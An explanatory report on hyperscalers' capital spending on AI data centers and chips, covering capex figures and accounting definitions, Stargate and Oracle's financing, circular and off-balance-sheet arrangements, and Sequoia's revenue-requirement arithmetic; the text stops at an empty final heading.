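# Big Tech capital spending on AI data centers and chips

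## What the companies report spending

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the largest technology companies have built data centers at a growing rate, mainly to train AI models and run them for customers. Four American companies, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), spend far more on this than anyone else. Such companies are usually called hyperscalers, meaning that they run very large data centers for their own services or for cloud customers, who rent computing over the internet. The four spent about $155 billion on property and equipment in 2023 and about $416 billion in 2025. In October 2026, their forecasts for the year totaled $720–740 billion.

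Most of the money goes to servers. An AI server holds accelerator chips, either Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or chips that the hyperscaler designs itself, along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Companies also pay for land, buildings, cooling, electrical gear and the network equipment that links thousands of servers so that they can work on one job. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* groups servers, network equipment, data center land and construction as "technical infrastructure" and lists offices separately. Reported capital spending leaves out some spending on power. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, which provides data center and energy infrastructure, for $4.8 billion in cash plus its debt, but cash flow statements list acquisitions separately from capital spending.

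### How the accounts record it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year. One quarter at Microsoft is enough to show the other terms. From April to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors, the business generated $55.4 billion in cash before any investment. That is operating cash flow. Microsoft paid out $35.8 billion for property and equipment, which is its cash capex. Subtract the second number from the first and $19.6 billion remains, the free cash flow. (Microsoft is now the exception here: free cash flow at the other three was negative in the third quarter of 2026.)

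In the same quarter, Microsoft began $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. A finance lease is a long lease that accounting rules treat much like buying the asset on credit. Microsoft counts the full value as capex when the lease starts, although it pays the cash over many years. Its headline capex for the quarter was therefore $41 billion, about $5 billion more than the cash it paid.

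Capital spending reduces profit later, through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. Servers that cost $6 billion and last six years reduce profit by $1 billion a year. Depreciation starts only when the asset is ready for use, which for a data center can be years after the first payment. This is why Alphabet could spend $91.4 billion on capex in 2025 and record only $21.1 billion of depreciation, up from $11.9 billion in 2023.

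### The four companies' figures

The table shows capital spending (capex) by calendar year, in billions of dollars, and the companies' published forecasts (guidance) for 2026 at three points in that year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as of January | 2026, as of July | 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
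| Amazon | 53 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72.2 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figures here cover calendar years, so they don't match its annual reports, which run from July to June. Both Microsoft's and Meta's figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth yearly survey by Charles Fitzgerald, an angel investor and consultant. The whole-number entries for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from his growth rates, except Amazon's 2023 entry, which is based on the $52.7 billion of purchases in its accounts. The guidance columns come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The January entry for Microsoft is his estimate, because the company had given no forecast for the calendar year.

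His numbers agree with the filings where they can be checked. Amazon (2026) reported $131.8 billion of purchases of property and equipment in 2025 and $2.9 billion of property acquired under finance leases, which add up to his $134.7 billion. His Alphabet figure is within $0.1 billion of the company's. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range.

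In April 2026, Microsoft expected to invest roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, about $25 billion of it because components had become more expensive. In July it lowered the forecast to about $175 billion, although the size of the investment had not changed (Fortune, 2026). The forecast fell because Microsoft had extended the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. Under US accounting rules, a lease that runs for the major part of an asset's remaining life is a finance lease. A shorter one is usually an operating lease, which is treated like ordinary rent and not counted as capital spending. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the longer useful life moved future leases out of the total.

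The October cut reflected a real delay. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood attributed the new figure of about $170 billion to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. If the lease change still accounts for $15 billion, the October total for all four companies would be about $735–755 billion under the April definition.

Even the $720–740 billion total combines figures that are measured differently. Amazon's $220 billion is cash capex. Microsoft's figure includes the full value of finance leases, while Meta's includes only its repayments on them during the year. Still, the total looks reachable. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion in spending by the four companies in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with just over $210 billion spent in the third.

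### What sets each company apart

Microsoft relies most on leased capacity. Finance leases made up $29 billion of its 2025 capex, about a quarter, and charts that show only cash purchases exclude all of it. Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion in leases that had not yet begun on June 30, 2026, according to *Microsoft*, a newsletter post by techstock01 that cites the company's annual filing.

Alphabet's accounts are the simplest because it has few finance leases, but its spending plans have differed the most from expectations. In February 2026 it forecast capital spending of up to $185 billion for the year, when analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). By July it had raised that forecast by $20 billion. Alphabet designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and uses them alongside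 Nvidia's. It has also begun selling TPU systems to others. Systems built for sale count as inventory, not capex, so its capex no longer includes all of its spending on AI hardware.

Amazon, too, has its own AI chip, Trainium. In February 2026 Amazon said it had 1.4 million second-generation chips in place, over 500,000 of them in Project Rainier, a cluster that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion, or 72%, of the company's 2025 capex. The remaining $38 billion or so went to other things, such as warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. According to Platformonomics, the most common mistake people make with Amazon's figures is treating all of its capex as data center spending.

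Meta has the lowest capex of the four in dollars but the highest as a share of revenue, at 44% in 2025. The other three run large cloud businesses and can rent out capacity they don't need. Meta has no cloud business on that scale, so it has to recover the cost of its data centers mostly through its own products, above all advertising, and has the fewest alternatives if its AI products disappoint.

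### Why totals for 2025 disagree

Published totals for 2025 run from about $380 billion to nearly $500 billion. Most of the gap comes from differences in definitions.

The $416 billion in the table includes new finance leases at Microsoft ($29 billion) and Amazon ($2.9 billion). Without them, the four companies' total is about $385 billion. Amazon also received $3.5 billion from equipment sales and incentives, which it subtracts from its spending when it calculates free cash flow. Subtracting that too reduces the total to about $381 billion.

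Differences in fiscal calendars can have the opposite effect. Microsoft spent more than $145 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Only half of that year fell in 2025, so comparing this figure with the other companies' results for calendar 2025 overstates Microsoft's spending for that year by at least $27 billion.

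*Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the highest total, nearly half a trillion dollars. That total includes a fifth company, Oracle, and counts Meta's new finance leases in full when they start, whereas Meta counts only the year's repayments.

Synergy Research counted $142 billion in capital spending by 21 hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2025, CIO Dive reported. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $114 billion for the four companies in that quarter.

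### A consistent series

To measure all five companies in the same way, Epoch AI uses the machine-readable tags that US-listed companies attach to each number in their accounts, and ignores the capex totals that executives give on earnings calls. For each quarter from 2022 through 2025, it adds cash paid for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases.

Some filings give only a running total for the year, so Epoch subtracts the previous total to get the quarterly figure. Microsoft's fiscal quarters match calendar quarters, but Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so Epoch assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. Meta and Oracle do not tag new finance leases directly, so Epoch infers them from changes in the value of leased assets and warns that this may understate them. Epoch leaves out operating leases.

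Epoch fits an exponential curve to the quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023 onward and estimates growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months.

The growth rate is probably slightly overstated because it starts from a low base, as AWS and Meta both cut their capex in 2023. The calendar-year totals in the table grew about 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and growth has not slowed since. In February 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion that year if the trend continued, but added that company statements and analysts pointed to a lower figure. By October, combined guidance from the four companies other than Oracle had reached $720–740 billion, 73–78% above their 2025 total. Some of that increase is inflation, since the $25 billion that Microsoft attributed to component prices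 accounts for six percentage points of the growth.

### Counting chips and sites

Spending is one measure of the buildout. Another is the number of chips and data centers, which some trackers count individually.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, has traced Microsoft's construction and leasing. It describes an extremely aggressive expansion in 2023 and 2024, driven mainly by OpenAI's needs, and then a "Big Pause". Platformonomics dates the pause to late 2024, when Microsoft slowed construction and walked away from leases for gigawatts of capacity (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). The pause is almost invisible in Microsoft's annual capital spending, which rose 56% in 2025, presumably because equipment for sites already under way kept arriving.

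The companies can also rank differently by the chips they own than by what they spend. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips and expresses their computing capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. By this measure, the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most because of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, although Alphabet ranked third in capex that year. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them, so each dollar probably buys more computing capacity. Amazon's capex total also includes its warehouses.

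Epoch's chip data does not capture every owner, and these estimates convert it using each chip's peak speed on one kind of arithmetic, which is a rough guide to useful work. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about twice as fast as capex. That growth mostly reflects a shift toward bigger campuses, along with better chips, so it does not measure the growth rate of the whole industry.

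### How much of it is AI

None of the four companies discloses what share of its capital spending goes to AI. Total capital spending is an upper limit on what they buy outright for AI, and the breakdowns they publish narrow the estimate only somewhat.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and network equipment and 35% into data centers. This split is by type of asset, so it doesn't show how much went to AI. Some of the servers may run Search or YouTube, and a new data center may be built only to house AI chips. Microsoft's categories don't separate out AI spending either. About three-quarters of its capex that quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, which it has said customers use for both AI and non-AI work.

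Epoch AI studied the change in Microsoft's stock of physical assets, which grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025. The stock grows with purchases and new leases and shrinks when the company retires old equipment, so the change leaves out most spending on replacing worn-out servers. Computer equipment contributed 57% of the growth and buildings 39%. Epoch attributes the additions mainly to AI, which is consistent with very little going to anything other than data centers. However, the attribution relies on what executives said on earnings calls, and Microsoft's filings do not separate AI equipment from the rest.

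The closest thing to a direct figure is an estimate by the credit research firm CreditSights, cited by Silicon Canals, that roughly 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would pay for AI infrastructure. Applying that share to the four companies' October guidance gives about $540–555 billion. Because this relies on a third party's estimate reported secondhand, it is accurate to an order of magnitude at most. Capex can also understate AI spending because it excludes AI capacity rented under operating leases, and Microsoft's recent accounting change moved more of its leases into that category.

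### Chinese companies

China's largest technology companies spend much less than the American ones. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The yearly average is less than a quarter of what Meta spent in 2025. Tencent reported capex of about 77 billion yuan (roughly $11 billion) for 2024, and Baidu's reported capex is smaller still. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no accounts, so any figure for it is an estimate or a press report. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. All of these amounts predate the increases that the American companies made during 2026.

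## Announced projects, leases and borrowed money

Companies record capital spending when they pay for equipment or start a finance lease. Announcements come earlier, often by years, and most of the largest figures in the news about AI data centers are announcements. A project usually begins with a nonbinding pledge. A customer then signs a contract for computing capacity, lenders and shareholders fund the site and the chips, and the data center starts running. Plans can shrink or stall at any of these stages. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of capacity in Pike County, Ohio. The lease is signed, but OpenAI starts paying only as the developer completes capacity, and construction still depends on permits and financing.

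### Stargate

The best-known pledge is Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, and would begin deploying the first $100 billion "immediately". The initial equity was to come from OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and Nvidia would build and operate the computing system with OpenAI, and Microsoft and the chip designer Arm were also technology partners. The announcement did not state each investor's contribution, or how much of the $100 billion they already had.

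In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had clashed over terms, including where to build, and had cut their near-term goal to one small data center by the end of the year. OpenAI responded almost immediately by announcing a much larger agreement with Oracle, according to Futuriom's *Stargate Mysteries Multiply* (2025). Both reports can be true, since Oracle could build its sites whether or not SoftBank and OpenAI agreed on theirs.

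The Oracle agreement covers up to 4.5 gigawatts and is worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to a joint statement that SoftBank (2025) published in September. The statement announced five more sites and put Stargate's total at nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion. In January, Stargate was a company with four shareholders, but by September the name referred to OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which also included projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The $500 billion is therefore best read as the sum of what several companies expect to spend on sites for OpenAI, rather than as a single fund.

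Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) tracked seven US sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total. In late April 2026, fifteen months after Stargate was announced, about 0.3 gigawatts was in operation, or 3% of the plan, all of it in Abilene, Texas. Epoch had first estimated 0.6 gigawatts but halved the figure after a post by Oracle implied that only 0.2 gigawatts was working. Oracle's figure covers power for the computers alone, while Epoch's includes cooling and other overheads. Companies use both measures, so one Texas site can be listed as either 1.4 or 2 gigawatts. Epoch expected Abilene to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2026 and most of the other sites to be complete in late 2028.

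The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that work in Shackelford County, Texas, was well under way by October, and that the state approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for the campus in November. The earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs, so builders had been working on a data center they did not yet have permission to run in full.

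### From OpenAI's contract to Oracle's debts

It is harder to say how much of Stargate has been financed, because each owner raises its own money. Under the 2025 plans, SoftBank was to own the hardware at two of the seven sites and Oracle at the other five. Oracle publishes accounts, so it is possible to trace the financing at those five.

OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year. Oracle cannot record the money as revenue until it delivers the computing, so it reports the undelivered part of all its contracts as a backlog. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August. Bank of America analysts attributed more than half of the previous quarter's $638 billion backlog to OpenAI, according to Pulse 2.0's *Oracle*.

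Outside developers, including Crusoe in Abilene and Vantage in Shackelford County, build the Stargate sites and rent them to Oracle on long leases. TechRadar reported that at the end of November 2025 Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Not all of that space is for OpenAI. Still, a five-year contract with a customer leaves at least ten years of rent uncovered, so Oracle will have to renew the contract or find another tenant.

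Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, up from $21.2 billion a year earlier, according to annual report figures cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Its operations generated $32 billion, so free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity that year. It planned to raise about $40 billion more the following year, half of it by selling shares gradually on the stock market, and had completed that share sale by September. Much of this money goes to Nvidia, whose chips Oracle installs and rents to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover Oracle's rent, interest and chip costs.

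Oracle has recently shifted some of the up-front spending on chips to its customers. On most of the large AI contracts it signed in the first half of 2026, the customer either pays for the chips in advance or buys them and supplies them to Oracle. These arrangements had reached $75 billion by June. They also make Oracle's cash flow harder to interpret. In the quarter to August, capex was $28.5 billion, or $18 billion after customer prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle reported free cash flow of minus $5 billion for that quarter. Companies normally count customer prepayments as operating cash flow, so without the roughly $10.5 billion of prepayments, free cash flow would probably have been about minus $16 billion.

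All of this depends on OpenAI being able to pay. In February 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might back away from a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, Oracle said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Oracle's statement shows that investment in OpenAI by Nvidia, a supplier, had become part of the case for lending to Oracle.

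### CoreWeave and circular financing

CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips. It has no advertising or software business to pay for the chips, so it borrows, using them and its customers' contracts as security. Its ability to repay depends on a few large customers continuing to pay. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing, and OpenAI had signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025.

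Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns some of its shares. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others. When a supplier puts money into its own customer, the arrangement is called circular financing. Oracle is in a similar but milder position, since it lists Nvidia among its largest cloud customers.

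Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but the money was its own, and all it has gained is shares in the startup. If the startup never finds paying users, the chipmaker has in effect given the products away. Now suppose the startup buys $100 billion of chips and raises the other $90 billion from lenders and its own customers, who have looked at the business and can lose their money. The investment then resembles the ordinary supplier finance that carmakers offer to buyers. The difference depends on how much of the money comes from sources other than the supplier, and whether the buyer would have bought as much without the supplier's help. The supplier's risk also depends on who could use the chips if the buyer failed. If other customers are waiting for them, the supplier is more likely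 to face a delay than a loss.

The Ohio campus shows how hard this test can be to apply. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own the site and lease it to OpenAI, and only Nvidia's systems will go into it. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else takes it, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A securities filing by Nvidia caps its guarantees at $105 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI’s Ohio AI Campus With Up To $105 Billion Guarantee*. DataCenterNews US reported that, in return, Nvidia expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips at the campus, and that its exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent.

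Most of Nvidia's support is a guarantee, not money for OpenAI to buy chips. OpenAI still has to pay the rent and somebody still has to buy the systems, so to that extent the demand is real. But lenders will finance the site partly on Nvidia's credit, and a site this large might not have been built on OpenAI's credit. Nvidia would most likely have to pay if demand for AI computing collapsed, when its own sales would be falling too. Telecom equipment makers that lent to their customers in the late 1990s had the same problem.

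### Debt that belongs to someone else

Meta owns 20% of the companies building two of its data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, so it doesn't have to borrow all the money itself. Fitzgerald puts the projects' expected total cost at $41 billion. Meta has committed to invest its 20% share, about $8 billion, leaving about $33 billion for outside investors and lenders. It will rent the buildings once they are ready, from 2028 in Texas and from 2029 in Louisiana.

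This is off-balance-sheet financing, meaning that a separate entity owes the debt and Meta does not report it as its own. If Meta had built both sites itself, the $41 billion would have counted as capital spending, which totaled $72.2 billion in 2025. Instead, most of the cost will appear in its accounts years later, as rent.

The entity can borrow cheaply only because investors believe that Meta will pay. When Meta announced the Louisiana venture with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025, it took leases with an initial term of only four years, with options to extend. Short leases keep Meta's reported obligation small, but they would leave investors with a specialized building if Meta chose not to extend. Meta therefore also guaranteed the value of the property, up to a cap, for the first 16 years of operation. As a result, Meta still bears much of the risk even though the debt is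 off its balance sheet.

Capex also leaves out purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy something later. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion of them, about ten times its 2025 capex, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. The agreements run over several years. They cover energy and inventory as well as data center equipment, so part of the $924 billion will never become capex.

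Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of spending commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle by late October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. These commitments are much firmer than a pledge like Stargate's because the companies have signed contracts. But some of the payments are spread over decades, so dividing the total by a single year's capex or revenue gives a meaningless ratio.

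### When spending overtook cash flow

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their operations. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined cash capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, excluding new finance leases, would soon exceed their combined operating cash flow. It fitted an exponential curve to each total, using quarterly data from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026.

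Cash flow grew about 23% a year and capex about 70%, so the ratio of capex to cash flow rose 38% a year (1.70/1.23). At that rate, capex that starts at 85% of cash flow would catch up in six months. Epoch extrapolated both trends and found that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow curve at a different date moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch did not model how much extra cash the new data centers would bring in.

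The table sets Epoch's projected crossing for each company against its results for the third quarter.

| | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | −$5 billion (June to August) |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

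The four companies other than Oracle had an estimated combined free cash flow of about minus $26 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or minus $31 billion with Oracle. Fitzgerald gives no quarterly total for the four, but in his figures their free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell by $88 billion, from $150.6 billion to $62.4 billion, when that quarter replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the sum. The companies had reported about $62 billion of free cash flow for the earlier quarter.

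The projection held up, and free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than their own trends implied. But one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Alphabet's result included a European Commission fine and a bill for inventory, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year. Over twelve months the four companies still had money left after capex, but 70% less than a year earlier.

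A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because it pays for its assets before it records their depreciation. All five companies were profitable when Epoch made its projection. But a company that spends more cash than it takes in has to use up savings, borrow or sell shares.

Much of the money is coming from bond markets. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, a Reuters report from November. In its Financial Stability Report that month, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and was concerned that trouble in one place would be more likely to spread. If OpenAI failed to pay its rent on the Ohio campus, for example, SB Energy, its lenders and Nvidia would all be affected. The Bank also thought that share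 prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls. It warned about what would happen if AI profits disappointed, but did not predict that they would.

### The pullback that did not come

Investors and analysts had seen signs of a retreat once before, in early 2025. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Investors reasoned that if good models could be trained that cheaply, the industry would need fewer chips. In February the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data center leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, and in March that it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. Futuriom forecast that spending would drop by 20–30%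 in 2026.

Spending by the four largest companies rose 66% in 2025, and their October 2026 guidance implied a further rise of 73–78%.

The fall in Nvidia's shares reflected investors' expectations, which they based on the cost of training a single model. Cheaper AI can also increase demand for chips, because people use more of it when the price drops. Microsoft's customers also still wanted computing power. TD Cowen itself linked the cancellations to Microsoft's decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work, and reported that Google and Meta had picked up some of the abandoned capacity. OpenAI took its business to Oracle. Microsoft's cancellations alone were therefore a misleading measure of demand, because much of it had moved to another company.

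A year later, Microsoft took over 900 megawatts adjacent to the Abilene site after OpenAI gave up a plan to expand the site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI's decision looked like a setback for Stargate.

Microsoft cut its spending guidance by $5 billion in October 2026 and attributed the cut to late deliveries. It was short of finished data centers, so the spending is more likely to slip into 2027 than to disappear. In the same round of results, Alphabet told investors to expect capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, unless the industry agrees to slow down.

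## How much revenue the spending needs

The spending pays off only if customers eventually pay enough for AI to cover it. Most estimates of the revenue needed start from Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and publishes its results every quarter. In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data center products, 110% more than a year earlier.

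### Nvidia's revenue as a proxy

Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of that revenue and other customers for $47.5 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's filing. Since May, Nvidia (2026) has defined "hyperscale" as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, a wider group than the four companies. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from neoclouds, industrial firms and other businesses with AI data centers, including some that Nvidia helps to finance. Treating all of Nvidia's data center revenue as Big Tech spending would overstate that spending by almost 80%.

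The proxy also leaves out a lot of spending. Nvidia's accounts don't include what Google and Amazon spend on their own chips, TPUs and Trainium, which do the same work as Nvidia's. *Tracking Trillions*, by Goldman Sachs analysts Lee and Greenbaum (2026), assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware. Buyers also pay separately for some of the memory in their data centers, and memory prices have risen sharply.

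In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage, and news reports did not establish which issues it covers, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The reports did point to a change in 2025, when Nvidia began assigning sales to the country of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address. Singapore, which had provided 22% of revenue one quarter earlier, no longer appeared in the breakdown of revenue by country, according to *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026).

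Such a change moves sales between countries without changing the total. It also doesn't affect the split between hyperscale and other customers, which depends on the type of business. Nothing reported so far justifies adjusting the $107.6 billion, although the SEC has not disclosed what it is looking for.

### Cahn's formula

Since 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has used Nvidia's sales to estimate how much revenue AI companies need to cover the spending. He takes Nvidia's data center revenue for a quarter, usually a forecast, and scales it up to a full year. He doubles that because chips make up about half the cost of a data center. Then he doubles it again because the companies selling AI need a 50% margin, so only half of their revenue can go toward the data center.

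In September 2023, Cahn calculated in *AI’s $200B Question* that $50 billion of chip sales would require $200 billion in revenue. He raised the figure to $600 billion in June 2024, in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*. Two years later, in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion. The table shows each step in billions of dollars.

| | Nvidia's data center run rate | Total data center cost (×2) | Revenue required (×2) |
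|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Recalculated with the October 2026 quarter | 430 | 861 | 1,722 |

For June 2024 through July 2026, the first two columns are calculated backward from Cahn's totals. The last row applies his method to Nvidia's latest quarter, but he has not published this figure. He normally uses a forecast, which would make it slightly higher. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, which has an extra week, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Without the extra week, and if data centers keep their 93% share of revenue, the requirement would be about $1.8 trillion.

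Cahn's second method doubles the hyperscalers' capex and doesn't use Nvidia's figures. He used a capex forecast of about $750 billion for 2026. Doubling the four companies' October guidance of $720–740 billion gives $1.44–1.48 trillion, which is again a recalculation and not Cahn's own figure.

Cahn's two methods agree partly because the amounts they leave out happen to be similar, though he regards the agreement as a sign that the arithmetic is consistent. Nvidia's hyperscale sales, annualized and doubled, come to about $480 billion, roughly $250 billion less than the guidance, which also covers TPUs, Trainium, ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses. Nvidia's total includes sales to neoclouds and other buyers whose spending is not in the guidance.

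The first doubling is fairly consistent with Goldman's assumptions. Lee and Greenbaum price a new Nvidia chip and its share of the server at $80,500. Each chip draws 3 kilowatts, which adds roughly $54,000 at their prices of $15 million per megawatt for the building and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. Including chips that Nvidia doesn't make, total spending is a little over $2 for every dollar of Nvidia hardware.

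Lee and Greenbaum's model uses these ratios to turn analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales into total AI capex. It gives $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about $7.6 trillion over the six years. At Cahn's 50% margin, that much capex would need about $15 trillion of revenue. But the model assumes that customers will buy the chips, so it is not evidence that demand will justify them. Lee and Greenbaum present it as a way to test assumptions about supply, not as a forecast.

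### One year's bill and the running total

The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's worth of data centers must earn over their lifetime, not what companies will spend or need to earn in 2026. Fernholz's *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* describes it as Cahn's new number for "AI infrastructure spending for 2026", but the hyperscalers plan to spend about half that.

Cahn also estimates that everything built since ChatGPT's launch has to earn roughly $3 trillion in lifetime revenue, which is close to the sum of his four published requirements ($3.14 trillion). Adding run rates overstates the total when sales are growing quickly, because a run rate treats the latest quarter as if it had lasted all year. Nvidia's reported quarterly data center revenue from February 2024 to October 2026 adds up to about $581 billion. Four times that is $2.3 trillion, and the first year after ChatGPT's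 launch would add perhaps $0.2 trillion. Cahn acknowledges that using actual sales would be more exact and says only that $3 trillion is the right ballpark.

His essays also describe a "hole", the part of the required revenue that likely AI revenue would not cover. In 2023, he assumed that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple would each make $10 billion a year from AI and six other companies $5 billion each. OpenAI's actual revenue was then $1 billion. That left at least $125 billion of the $200 billion uncovered. By June 2024, he put the hole at $500 billion. Most of the revenue Cahn subtracted was hypothetical, and he called the inputs "dummy assumptions".

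Subtracting one year's revenue from a lifetime requirement works if capex stays level. Suppose the chips companies buy each year need to bring in $200 billion over their lives. Once the first chips start to wear out, several years' purchases are in use at the same time, and together they need to bring in $200 billion a year. But when capex doubles about every 15 months, most of the chips are new and have barely begun to earn revenue, so the subtraction overstates how far revenue is behind.

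### What customers pay for AI now

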